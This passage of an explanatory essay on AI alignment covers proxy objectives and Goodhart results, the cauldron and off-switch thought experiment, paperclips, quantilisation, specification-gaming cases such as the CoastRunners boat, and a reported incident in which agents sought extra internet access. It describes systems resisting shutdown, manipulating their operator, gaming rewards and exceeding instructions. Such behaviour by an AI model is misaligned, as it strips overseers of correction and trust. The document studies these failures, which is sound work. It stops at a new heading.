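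Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher. Reaching these minimums may be harmless. If *b* can't fall below 2, the robot stops at *a* = 8 with a utility of 2.77, which is higher than at the start.

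The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility *u*, however low, the robot will eventually bring utility down to *u* or less, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out, if two conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the set of possible states worth at least *u* must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every choice of *u*. Roughly, a state far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or worse than *u*. Compactness is also necessary for the guarantee, because without it there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can push as high as possible while utility keeps returning to at least *u*.

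The proof is short, and the table can illustrate it. Let *u* be 2.20. Among all possible states worth at least 2.20, one has the highest proxy score (compactness ensures that such a state exists), and here it is *a* = 9, *b* = 1. Now take a little more from *b* and give it to *a*. The new state is possible, and it scores higher than every state worth 2.20 or more. A robot that keeps approaching the highest score must end up among states like this one, all of them worth less than 2.20. The same argument works for *u* = −100. (The theorem lets attributes take any value, whereas logarithms need positive numbers, but the example fits if we measure each attribute by its logarithm.)

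Compactness holds if each attribute has diminishing returns and some technical requirements are met. Diminishing returns here means that the utility added by a further unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Most things people want seem to have this property; a second bathroom, for example, improves a house less than the first. If utility were *a* + *b* instead, every division of the budget would give a utility of exactly 10, and optimising the proxy *a* would do no harm.

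The requirement that an omitted attribute can fall far enough is easier to doubt. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content feed has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, the sum of their squares can be at most 100, and the proxy includes only the first two. Suppose the feed starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system increases the proxy, utility rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5, and then drops to 14.1, with the two omitted ones at 0. The feed ends up worse than it began, but the omitted attributes fall no further. A well-being of −5 would count as much toward the limit of 100 as +5, so the system gains nothing by going below zero.

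The model also assumes that the robot can lower any attribute without making the state impossible, but attributes often depend on each other. Let *a* be a factory's output and *b* its workers' rest. Exhausted workers produce less, so suppose output can never exceed four times rest. The robot then can't go beyond *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, and utility ends at 2.77, just as if someone had set a minimum for rest. Rest is protected even though it isn't in the objective, because production depends on it. Production may not depend on clean water in the river behind the factory, in which case nothing stops the robot from polluting it.

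### Mentioning everything, with the wrong weights

An objective that leaves nothing out escapes the theorem but can still cause large losses. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off differently, following up Neth's (2026) criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered too narrow a range of proxies. In one of their examples, an agent runs a restaurant, and its objective rises with both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Better ingredients cost more, so the budget covers fewer meals. Cross and colleagues prove that for any efficient combination of the two, some objective that rises with both has its maximum there, even for the combination with the most meals and no satisfaction at all.

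In the two-attribute example, at least, getting the diminishing returns right matters far more than getting the weights exactly right. Suppose the proxy is *w* ln *a* + ln *b*, where the correct *w* is 1. The robot then chooses *a* = 10*w*/(*w* + 1). With *w* = 2, the true utility is 3.10, against a best possible 3.22, so doubling one weight lowers true utility only slightly. It takes *w* = 9 to bring utility back down to 2.20 and *w* = 99 to reach −0.01. By contrast, a proxy of 1.01*a* + *b* has nearly equal weights but no diminishing returns. A unit of *a* is always worth slightly more than a unit of *b* under this proxy, so the robot moves the entire budget to *a*, and true utility falls without limit.

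Cross and colleagues also consider an agent whose values match people's in nearly every state. At a railway junction with two switches, people rate the four settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a collision. An agent that agrees on the first three but rates the collision 1 will cause it if it optimises hard enough. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and an objective that rates all but one correctly can still fail in the same way.

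This proves only that such objectives exist. The error has to fall on one of the worst states and be large enough to make that state look like the best. In a version of the proof for continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues construct the bad objective by adding a thin spike at the worst state, and they concede that this is not a particularly natural function. They do not estimate how likely training is to produce such an objective.

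### Rewarding the step before the goal

Designers often reward progress towards a goal because a system reaches the goal itself too rarely to learn from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a small example in which this produces the worst possible behaviour, even though the objective leaves nothing out and only one number in it is wrong.

The agent moves between three states. It earns 0 per step in the common state, −1 in an intermediate state and *M* at the goal. When it tries to leave the common state, it succeeds with a small probability *ε* and reaches the intermediate state. One more move takes it to the goal, and from there it always returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common or the intermediate state as long as it chooses.

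With *M* = 20 and *ε* = 1/15, a round trip lasts 17 steps on average, with 15 in the common state and one in each of the other two. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 per trip, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best any policy can do. The worst is −1 per step, which the agent gets by entering the intermediate state and staying there.

Now suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and changes the intermediate state's reward from −1 to *M*/20, which is 1. Staying there earns 1 per step, but the round trip earns 21/17, or about 1.24, so the agent still behaves well. If *ε* is 1/30, however, a round trip takes 32 steps and earns only 21/32, or about 0.66 per step. The agent therefore goes to the intermediate state and stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, when it could have had 0.59. The goal's reward is still twenty times as large as the intermediate state's, but the agent can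 collect it only once in 32 steps, while it can collect the smaller reward at every step. According to a lemma in the extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), staying becomes the better choice for this bonus when *ε* falls below 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues attribute the designer's mistake to confusing reward with value. The value of a state is roughly what the agent can expect to earn from there on, compared with its average. The intermediate state is unpleasant in itself but has a high value because the goal is one move away. Their theorem covers every proxy that mixes some fixed share of value into the reward. However small the share, the agent ends up with −1 per step if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough. For a share of 10 per cent, the proof needs an *M* above 900 and an average wait of more than 30 steps. The smaller the designer's error, the rarer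 and more rewarding the goal must be for the proof to apply.

The theorem applies only to this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect few real rewards to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But they think the danger extends to any setting where a very good state is hard to revisit and an unrewarding state on the way to it is easy to stay in. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent with a reward learned from human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder, because the learned reward was high there. People tend to prefer clips in which the player is getting close to the key, and the usual method of learning from such choices treats getting close as good in itself.

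The other illustration is a hypothetical AI therapist for patients who wash their hands obsessively. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. If the AI gets credit for each short success, and nothing more once the patient is cured, it gets the most credit by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

In simple cases, designers can reward progress without changing which behaviour is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999. The designer gives a bonus when the agent moves closer to the goal and subtracts it when the agent moves away or starts again. In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state would then earn no further bonus, only the original −1. This works if the designer knows which part of the reward is the bonus, but a reward learned from people's choices does not separate the bonus from the rest.

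### Goodhart's law as mathematics

These results are all precise versions of Goodhart's law. Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved a more general one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) summarises it as showing that optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Since almost every proxy can therefore do harm in principle, it is more useful to know how much harm, and after how much optimisation. Gao and colleagues (2023) optimised against a learned reward and saw true performance first rise and then fall, much as in the table above.

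*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on two recent papers that relate the outcome of selecting by an imperfect score to the size of its rare errors. Suppose a publisher uses a program that scores each manuscript as its true quality plus an error. The error is usually small, but occasionally the program overrates a manuscript enormously. If the publisher picks the highest-scoring of ten manuscripts, he will probably get a good book. If he picks the highest-scoring of a million, he will almost certainly get one with an enormous error, and its quality may be no better than average. If instead quality varied enormously and the errors were always small, the highest-scoring of a million would be a masterpiece.

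The result depends on whether the error or the true goal has the heavier tail, meaning the greater share of extreme values. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimisation stays useful (benign Goodhart). As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless (weak Goodhart) and then harmful (strong Goodhart). It would harm the publisher if whatever inflates a book's score, such as padding, also makes the book worse.

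Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a general-purpose AI system, because measuring the error would require a formula for the true goal. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as ending training early or restricting the model's size. The results they rely on hold for particular families of probability distributions, so this default is a judgement rather than a theorem. An arbitrary limit may still be better than none, but their argument provides no way to choose one, because developers cannot be sure that a limit is low enough without knowing where optimisation becomes harmful.

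Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more hopeful case for limiting optimisation in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where they prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the designer conveys very little about what he wants, there is a proxy and a degree of optimisation that together do better than a harmless but uninformed policy. The agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from that policy, and a heavier penalty means less optimisation. The law does not identify the right proxy or penalty. In the two-attribute example, a robot that starts at *a* = 1 improves the outcome if it stops anywhere before 9. If it starts at *a* = 4, it has to stop before 6. The closer the attributes already are to balance, the less a crude proxy can help and the sooner the robot must stop.

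The same paper estimates how much information a designer would have to specify to make a fixed objective safe without any limit. It is at least the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. The factor of 1/*p* arises because the designer's first choice may be impossible, so he needs a long list of alternatives. For a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome would take terabytes and that the list would contain millions or billions of outcomes.

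Those figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of all the others. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, *p* is one in a million, and the agent has to reach a safe outcome half the time, then the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. The minimum becomes astronomical only if safe outcomes are far rarer. Independence is also unrealistic, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but for the coding agent they keep the large multiplier by assuming that a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it.

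### Changing the proxy as the system runs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the person sets the proxy once and never intervenes. They see this as the assumption to change and examine two remedies.

One remedy is to have the robot keep every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, with 4 units of the budget unused, the robot can raise *a* to 5, which raises utility from 1.61 to 3.22. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, the budget is fully used and the robot can't do anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to keep a large and unknown set of attributes constant, and penalties for side effects face the same difficulty.

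The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a robot could destroy a great deal of *b* for a tiny gain in *a* before anyone reacts, and the only safe response to such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot takes from *b* only what it spends on *a*. The person then names the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resources. Under these conditions, they prove that utility rises as long as the robot stays close enough to where it started. Once it moves beyond that range, she has to choose again.

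In the two-attribute example, she starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 9 and names *a* as the proxy. If she checks after every unit, she sees utility rise until *a* = 5, where both attributes matter equally, and stops the robot there. If she checks only after every five units, the robot reaches *a* = 6, she switches the proxy to *b*, and at the next check *a* is back at 1. If her first check comes after 8.99 units, utility is already −2.30. The method therefore works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to respond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In the combined method, she repeatedly names the attributes that matter most and least to her at that moment, and the robot holds all the others constant.

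Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) recommends a related approach, in which the system keeps learning about the reward while it operates, especially when a wrong guess could do serious damage. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes replacing the single objective with several proxies, each with an acceptable level of loss. If the two-attribute robot had to keep *a* at 4 or more and *b* at 3 or more, any division of the full budget would give a utility of at least 3.04, close to the maximum.

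However, thresholds protect *b* only if someone has thought of *b*. Updating the proxy requires less foresight, but the person still has to notice an attribute getting worse before she can add it. In the content feed, revenue is easy to measure, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure, so she is least likely to notice a decline in the attribute that most needs correcting. She also has to remain able to change the proxy, and a robot maximising the current one may score higher if she can't change it.

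## Cauldrons, paperclips and goals with no stopping point

Being able to change the proxy later is a safeguard only while the system has no reason to prevent the change. Even a modest goal can give it such a reason, as in the best-known example, where the task is to fill a pot with water.

### One full cauldron

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, and it floods the workshop. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treated the scene as a programming problem in a 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In his version, Mickey gives the broom a utility function, also called an objective function, that equals 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom looks for the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average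 of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Since the only values are 1 and 0, the expected utility equals the probability that the cauldron is full.

The formula is less safe than it looks. It has a maximum and gives no points for extra buckets, but the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, and another bucket helps in both cases.

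Suppose that another round of buckets raises the probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which adds 0.009 to the expected utility. Mickey also cares about other outcomes, and Soares assigns values to some of them: −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone dies and +0.2 if the result is funny. With these values, a gain of 0.009 is worth at most a 0.09 per cent chance of a flood, or nine chances in a billion of a death. The broom's formula doesn't include floods or deaths, so no risk of either is too high for the same gain. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and Mickey's score counts only the cauldron and the flood.

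| Action once the cauldron looks full | Chance it is full | Chance of a flood | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 99% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Keep pouring | 99.9% | 30% | 0.999 | −2.001 |
| Divert the river into the workshop | 99.99% | 100% | 0.9999 | −9.0001 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had used the same formula in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI published as *AI Alignment*. He remarked that the formula would do no harm if the robot could only leave the cauldron empty or fill it, because the highest-scoring outcome would be the one Mickey wanted. The formula becomes a problem when the robot has more options.

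### Why the broom would resist the off switch

If Mickey might stop the broom too early, the broom can raise its expected score by preventing him. If the chance of an early stop is 2 per cent, disabling the switch adds up to 0.02, more than twice what the extra buckets add. To do this, the broom needs only a model of the world good enough to predict that it will carry no water once switched off, and it doesn't have to fear death.

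Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Instrumental goals that help with many final goals are called convergent. Soares lists remaining operational, acquiring resources and learning about the environment as examples. In an illustration he borrows from Russell, a robot sent to fetch milk takes the safer road because it can't deliver the milk if a car hits it.

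Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) emphasise in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the argument is conditional. Resources or continued operation may become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. For example, if the broom has no action that affects the switch, the incentive does not change its behaviour.

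Mickey could try to write the off button into the formula. Suppose the broom gets 1 for filling the cauldron if nobody has pressed the button, and 1 for suspending itself if someone has. Suspending itself is easy and filling a cauldron is uncertain, so the broom does better if someone presses the button, and it has a reason to trick Mickey into pressing it. If suspension were the harder task, the broom would have a reason to keep him away from the button.

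A more careful version adds a constant to the suspension score so that the two cases are equally good. If the best the broom can expect is 0.99 from filling and 1 from suspending itself, the constant is −0.01. The broom then gains nothing by pressing or guarding the button. However, Soares explains that this broom behaves as if the probability of anyone pressing the button were zero. It has no reason to keep the button working, so it might delete the button's code as useless, or build helper brooms that ignore it. In 2017 he knew of no formula that avoided all these problems.

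### Paperclips

The paperclip maximiser appears twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). The first mention is in a list of ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, might differ from people. A superintelligence need not have human motives. It could be content to serve humanity, or its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

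Bostrom returns to paperclips when he discusses risk. He imagines a well-meaning team making a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, so that it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He also describes a subtler danger, a future that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

Bostrom used the paperclip story to make two general points, though people often retell it as a forecast about a badly run factory. He argued that great intelligence does not bring humane motives with it, and that a mistake in the goal of a very powerful system could be a disaster. The encyclopaedia entry *paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips suit the purpose because hardly anyone would build such a machine, and because the goal seems harmless and carries little emotional weight, unlike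 curing cancer or winning wars. Bostrom's paper concludes that overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, since it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology.

The paper also explains why the machine would defend its goal. A system that aims at X will not turn itself into one that aims at Y if that makes X less likely. Bostrom offered this mainly as reassurance that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but the same argument implies that a mistaken goal would be hard to correct.

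### Smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the built-in values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by such pictures.

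In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answers that examples do not determine the boundary of a category. Suppose the training set has three smiles labelled positive and various frowns, cats and boats labelled negative. A rule that counts only human smiles fits every example, but so does a rule that also counts molecular smiley-faces. Which rule the machine adopts depends on how it generalises. People immediately see that a molecular smiley-face is wrong because they know what they wanted the machine for.

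He then concedes Hibbard's point and imagines a machine that has exactly the right concept of a human smile. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces into permanent smiles and manufacture copies. Hibbard's objection that a clever machine would tell a real smile from a molecular picture of one therefore applies only to the pictures. A machine that recognises smiles correctly could still produce the permanent ones, because its objective was smiles and the intended goal was happiness.

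The smile example was a criticism of a particular published proposal. It shows that a learned concept can fit all its examples and still include things nobody wanted, and that good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. The example does not establish that a learned concept of happiness would include molecular pictures of smiles.

### What makes these goals dangerous

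These examples combine three features that retellings tend not to distinguish. One is an objective with no upper limit. Another paperclip would always raise the score, so the system always has a use for more steel.

Filling the cauldron, by contrast, is a bounded objective, but the broom keeps trying to make it more certain that the cauldron is full. It puts effort into backups, checks and protection rather than a growing output. In an ordinary workshop this may waste a few buckets, but it becomes dangerous when the remaining ways to increase certainty are destructive.

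Neither kind of objective matters much without the third ingredient, enough capability to act on it. A chess program uses all its computing power to try to win, but it is harmless because its only actions are chess moves. In Marklund and colleagues' model, catastrophe results from competence. They imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot maximising an equally arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

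Flooding a workshop does far less damage than covering a planet with factories. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a scale with two reference points. Baseline value is what people would have had if nobody had deployed the system. Orthogonal value is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly what remains when the benefits of past human effort are gone. If we set these at 100 and 0, a broken vase might leave the world at 99.99, and the paperclip factories might leave it near 0. A malicious machine could push the value far below 0, but the worry here is an indifferent machine, which they compare to people who cut down a rainforest without wishing to hurt the animals.

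### Capping the score and charging for effort

The simplest repair for the paperclip machine is a cap, such as no further reward after a million paperclips. This removes some bad incentives. Suppose one plan reliably makes a million paperclips, and another has a 1 per cent chance of making a billion and otherwise makes none. Without the cap, the gamble is worth ten million paperclips on average, so the machine takes it. The cap reduces the gamble's average reward to a hundredth of the safe plan's.

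But a machine whose goal is capped at a million paperclips has the same problem as in the cauldron example. It may have miscounted, or some of the paperclips may be faulty, so it can always raise the probability of having a million by making more, recounting them or guarding the warehouse.

The cap does make it easier to penalise effort, because the remaining gains are tiny. Suppose each extra bucket cuts the chance of an empty cauldron to a tenth of what it was, starting from 10 per cent, and the formula subtracts 0.001 per bucket. The first extra bucket gains 0.09 and the second 0.009. The third would gain 0.0009, which is less than the penalty, so the broom stops after two.

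A penalty for each bucket works if fetching buckets is the only way to fill the cauldron, but a broom that can open a sluice gate can fill it with river water and avoid the penalty. Penalising the broom's own energy use gives it a reason to build another broom whose energy use isn't counted. Effort is also a poor measure of harm. The robot in the earlier example broke the vase because walking around it took two more steps, and a penalty for effort would make breaking it more attractive.

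Penalising changes to the world is closer to what Mickey wants, but Yudkowsky describes ways this can fail beyond those seen in simulated rooms. If the penalty depends on how many things an action affects, it fails once the system learns physics, because every moving object exerts a tiny gravitational pull on every other, so all actions receive the same penalty. If it depends on how far the world departs from one in which the system did nothing, a machine that cures a patient's cancer might make sure the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics unchanged. Soares called the general problem of getting a system not to try too hard "mild optimization" and listed it as open.

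### Choosing among ordinary good actions

Another approach keeps the formula but changes the rule for choosing actions. A satisficer accepts any action that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. It can therefore stop early, but it can also divert the river, which easily passes the threshold. A satisficer might even build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result.

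The MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer begins with a base distribution that gives each action a probability, for example the probability that a person would take it. The system ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10 or 1 per cent of the distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a person will probably get a good one without inspecting any.

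Suppose there are 1,000 ways to fill the cauldron, and a human apprentice is equally likely to use any of them. The highest-scoring one is to divert the river, which floods the workshop and leaves Mickey 10 points worse off. The other 999 are harmless. The first column of figures gives assumed averages for the actions each rule can choose.

| Rule | Chance of a full cauldron | Chance of choosing the river | Expected flood cost | Mickey's expected score |
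|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the apprentice | 80% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Pick from the best 100 | 97% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Pick from the best 10 | 99% | 10% | 1 | −0.01 |
| Maximise | 99.99% | 100% | 10 | −9.0001 |

Picking from the best 100 gives Mickey the best result of the four, although the broom's formula still does not mention floods. Taylor proved that a system choosing from the top 10 per cent of actions has an expected harm at most ten times that of the base distribution, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. For the top 1 per cent, the limit is a hundred times. The designer does not have to know what the harms are, only that ordinary behaviour seldom causes them.

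Even a small risk, multiplied by ten, adds up when the system chooses often. If Mickey uses the 10 per cent rule for 100 cauldrons, choosing afresh each time, the chance of at least one flood is 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the apprentice. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, since limiting expected harm to ten times the ordinary level gives little protection when that level is already high.

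The guarantee also assumes that the effects the formula leaves out can only make things worse. *When to use quantilization* examines what happens without this assumption. If the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. For example, the apprentice might often clear the drain, which prevents floods but lowers the score by delaying the filling. Picking from the best 100 could remove this habit. If there is a known limit to how bad the omitted effects can be, maximising has a guarantee too, and there may be little reason not to maximise.

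The most serious limitation is probably that people want powerful systems to do things people can't. If only one in a million plans that a human might propose would cure a given cancer, a quantiliser has to choose from about the top millionth to have a good chance of finding one. The guarantee then allows expected harm up to a million times that of an ordinary human plan. Quantilisation seems best suited to tasks where being somewhat better than a good human is enough.

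### Systems that do not maximise

The usual objection to these examples is that engineers don't build systems like the broom. Marklund and colleagues concede much of this. Their theorems on how a fixed reward leads to catastrophe assume an agent that fully maximises it, but in practice developers often stop reinforcement learning early and penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. They then deploy the model with its parameters frozen, so it is not explicitly optimising any outcome while people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems are safe.

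These habits resemble the repairs above. Early stopping limits effort, and a penalty for leaving the original behaviour is much like quantilisation. Another common technique generates *k* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so no answer becomes more than *k* times as likely as before. The objection is therefore a good one against treating the cauldron as a description of current products. It is a weaker reason to expect safety later, because developers choose how much to optimise and have commercial reasons to choose more.

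Yudkowsky replies that an agent advanced enough to avoid all waste from inconsistent preferences will behave as if it had a utility function, whether or not engineers wrote one. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for taxi rides in a circle. But a utility function can also give value to stopping when asked, or to working in an ordinary way, so an agent with consistent preferences need not fill the cauldron whatever the consequences.

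A newer argument is that a system can resist shutdown without maximising anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends earlier results about maximisers to other decision rules, including quantilisation and taking the best of several random options. As a simplified illustration, suppose that switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps nine others within reach. If the ten outcomes have random scores, there is a 90% chance that the best one requires staying on. A system that picks at random from the top two is equally likely to stay on.

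However, that result assumes that all outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and training does not assign scores at random. If the base distribution came from apprentices who resist Mickey only 1 per cent of the time, a system choosing from the top tenth of that distribution would resist at most 10 per cent of the time. A system's tendency to stay on therefore depends heavily on what it would ordinarily do.

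There is now some direct evidence of instrumental goals arising in agents that nobody designed as pure maximisers and that had no explicit formula like the broom's. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated an OpenAI evaluation in which over 1,200 agents had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve legitimately. The agents worked hard to get better internet access, although their instructions didn't ask for it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents often reasoned that a capability might be useful to the group in general, without a specific plan for using it. Impossible tasks put unusual pressure on a system, so we can't infer from this incident how common such behaviour is in everyday use.

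## Boat races, coding tests and scoring well without doing the task

A system that can't do a task may still score well on it. This happens when the objective rewards a sign of success, such as points in a game or a passed test, that can appear without the success itself. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room still delivers its box, but the systems in the cases below score well without completing their tasks.

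### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. It included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms and trained an agent to maximise the score.

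The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat hit them. It drove in a wide circle, timing each lap to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

Circling can outscore racing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the course has 60 targets worth a point each and takes two minutes to complete, while a lap of the lagoon takes five seconds and earns three points. After two minutes, the racing boat has finished with 60 points, while the circling boat has 72 and can keep scoring because the lagoon's targets never run out.

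The agent's 20 per cent lead over human players shows that the most rewarding behaviour it found was something other than racing. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so a person who set out to collect points might have done as well as the agent or better.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus for progress towards a goal, like the one that kept Marklund and colleagues' agent in its intermediate state. OpenAI had not added this bonus, though. The game's makers had designed the scoring for people, who want to finish a race anyway and treat the targets as an extra, while the agent had only the points to guide it. A proxy can work for years among people because they already care about the rest of the goal, and then fail as soon as a machine uses it alone.

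Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the OpenAI post, suggest ways to avoid writing the reward by hand. An agent could imitate recordings of people playing, since nearly all of them would try to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's attempts, and Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could learn from many racing games what such games usually reward, but if those games barely penalise leaving the road, it might conclude that the penalty is small everywhere.

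### A flipped block and a robot with its eyes shut

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego block and stack it on another. In the basic version, the agent got one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise. This gave an untrained agent very little to learn from, so the researchers also designed rewards for the intermediate steps.

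One reward for this task depended on the height of the red block's underside while the arm wasn't touching the block. In a finished stack, that underside is one block's height above the table. The agent instead turned the red block upside down on the table, which raised the underside at least as high and was much easier than lifting the block and lining it up with another.

The height of the block's underside is a good sign of stacking as long as the block stays the right way up. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to forget one of these conditions because people don't picture a stack upside down. The mistake did little harm, since the agents that Popov and colleagues report on learned to stack reliably in fewer than ten million simulated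 steps.

Amodei and colleagues describe a fictional robot whose job is to clean an office. If its designers reward it for not seeing any mess, it can get a perfect score by closing its eyes or covering the mess with something opaque. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it may make new ones. If they notice that good cleaning usually uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain.

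Capping the reward removes some of the paperclip machine's bad incentives, but it doesn't help here, because a robot with its eyes shut gets exactly the same score as a robot with its eyes open in a clean office. The robot can judge the office only through its camera. Amodei and colleagues note that in theory there is always a reward, based only on what the robot sees and does, that is equivalent to the true one, but they expect it to be too complicated to use in most cases. It would have to account for how likely the office is to be clean given the robot's whole history, so that a robot that shut its eyes in a dirty office would get no credit.

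The same paper mentions a case from real electronics. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best of many candidate designs, to produce a circuit that keeps time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer.

The boat and the block were observed in simulations, the radio was observed in hardware, and the cleaning robot is a thought experiment. The cleaning robot shows the cause most clearly, because it is easy to see why closing its eyes satisfies the formula.

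### What a list of cases can show

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, gathered cases like these in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which combines several earlier lists. It is meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack, not solutions that are merely poor. By April 2020 it had about 60 entries. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

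The list's 60 cases don't show how common such failures are, because nobody knows how many objectives researchers tried over the same period without anything odd happening. A case also gets onto the list only if someone notices it and thinks it worth telling, which favours funny and visible failures. A researcher who quickly spots and corrects a bad reward has little reason to publish the episode, and nobody may notice a robot that uses slightly too much bleach. The true number of failures is therefore certainly higher than 60, but the typical one is probably less dramatic than those on the list.

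The list is better evidence of breadth. Its examples come from many unconnected research groups and involve evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning, so it is hard to blame them on one faulty method or a few careless designers.

Many entries involve bugs in a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues consider them relevant to the real world too, because the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption about how the simulator works. Someone who builds a system to optimise traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. A capable enough system could find one. The argument is fair in principle, although the traffic system is hypothetical.

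To measure how often AI systems hack tasks, researchers need a fixed set of tasks, a record of every attempt and a reliable way to tell a hack from a genuine solution. Programming tasks come close to providing all three.

### Coding agents and impossible tests

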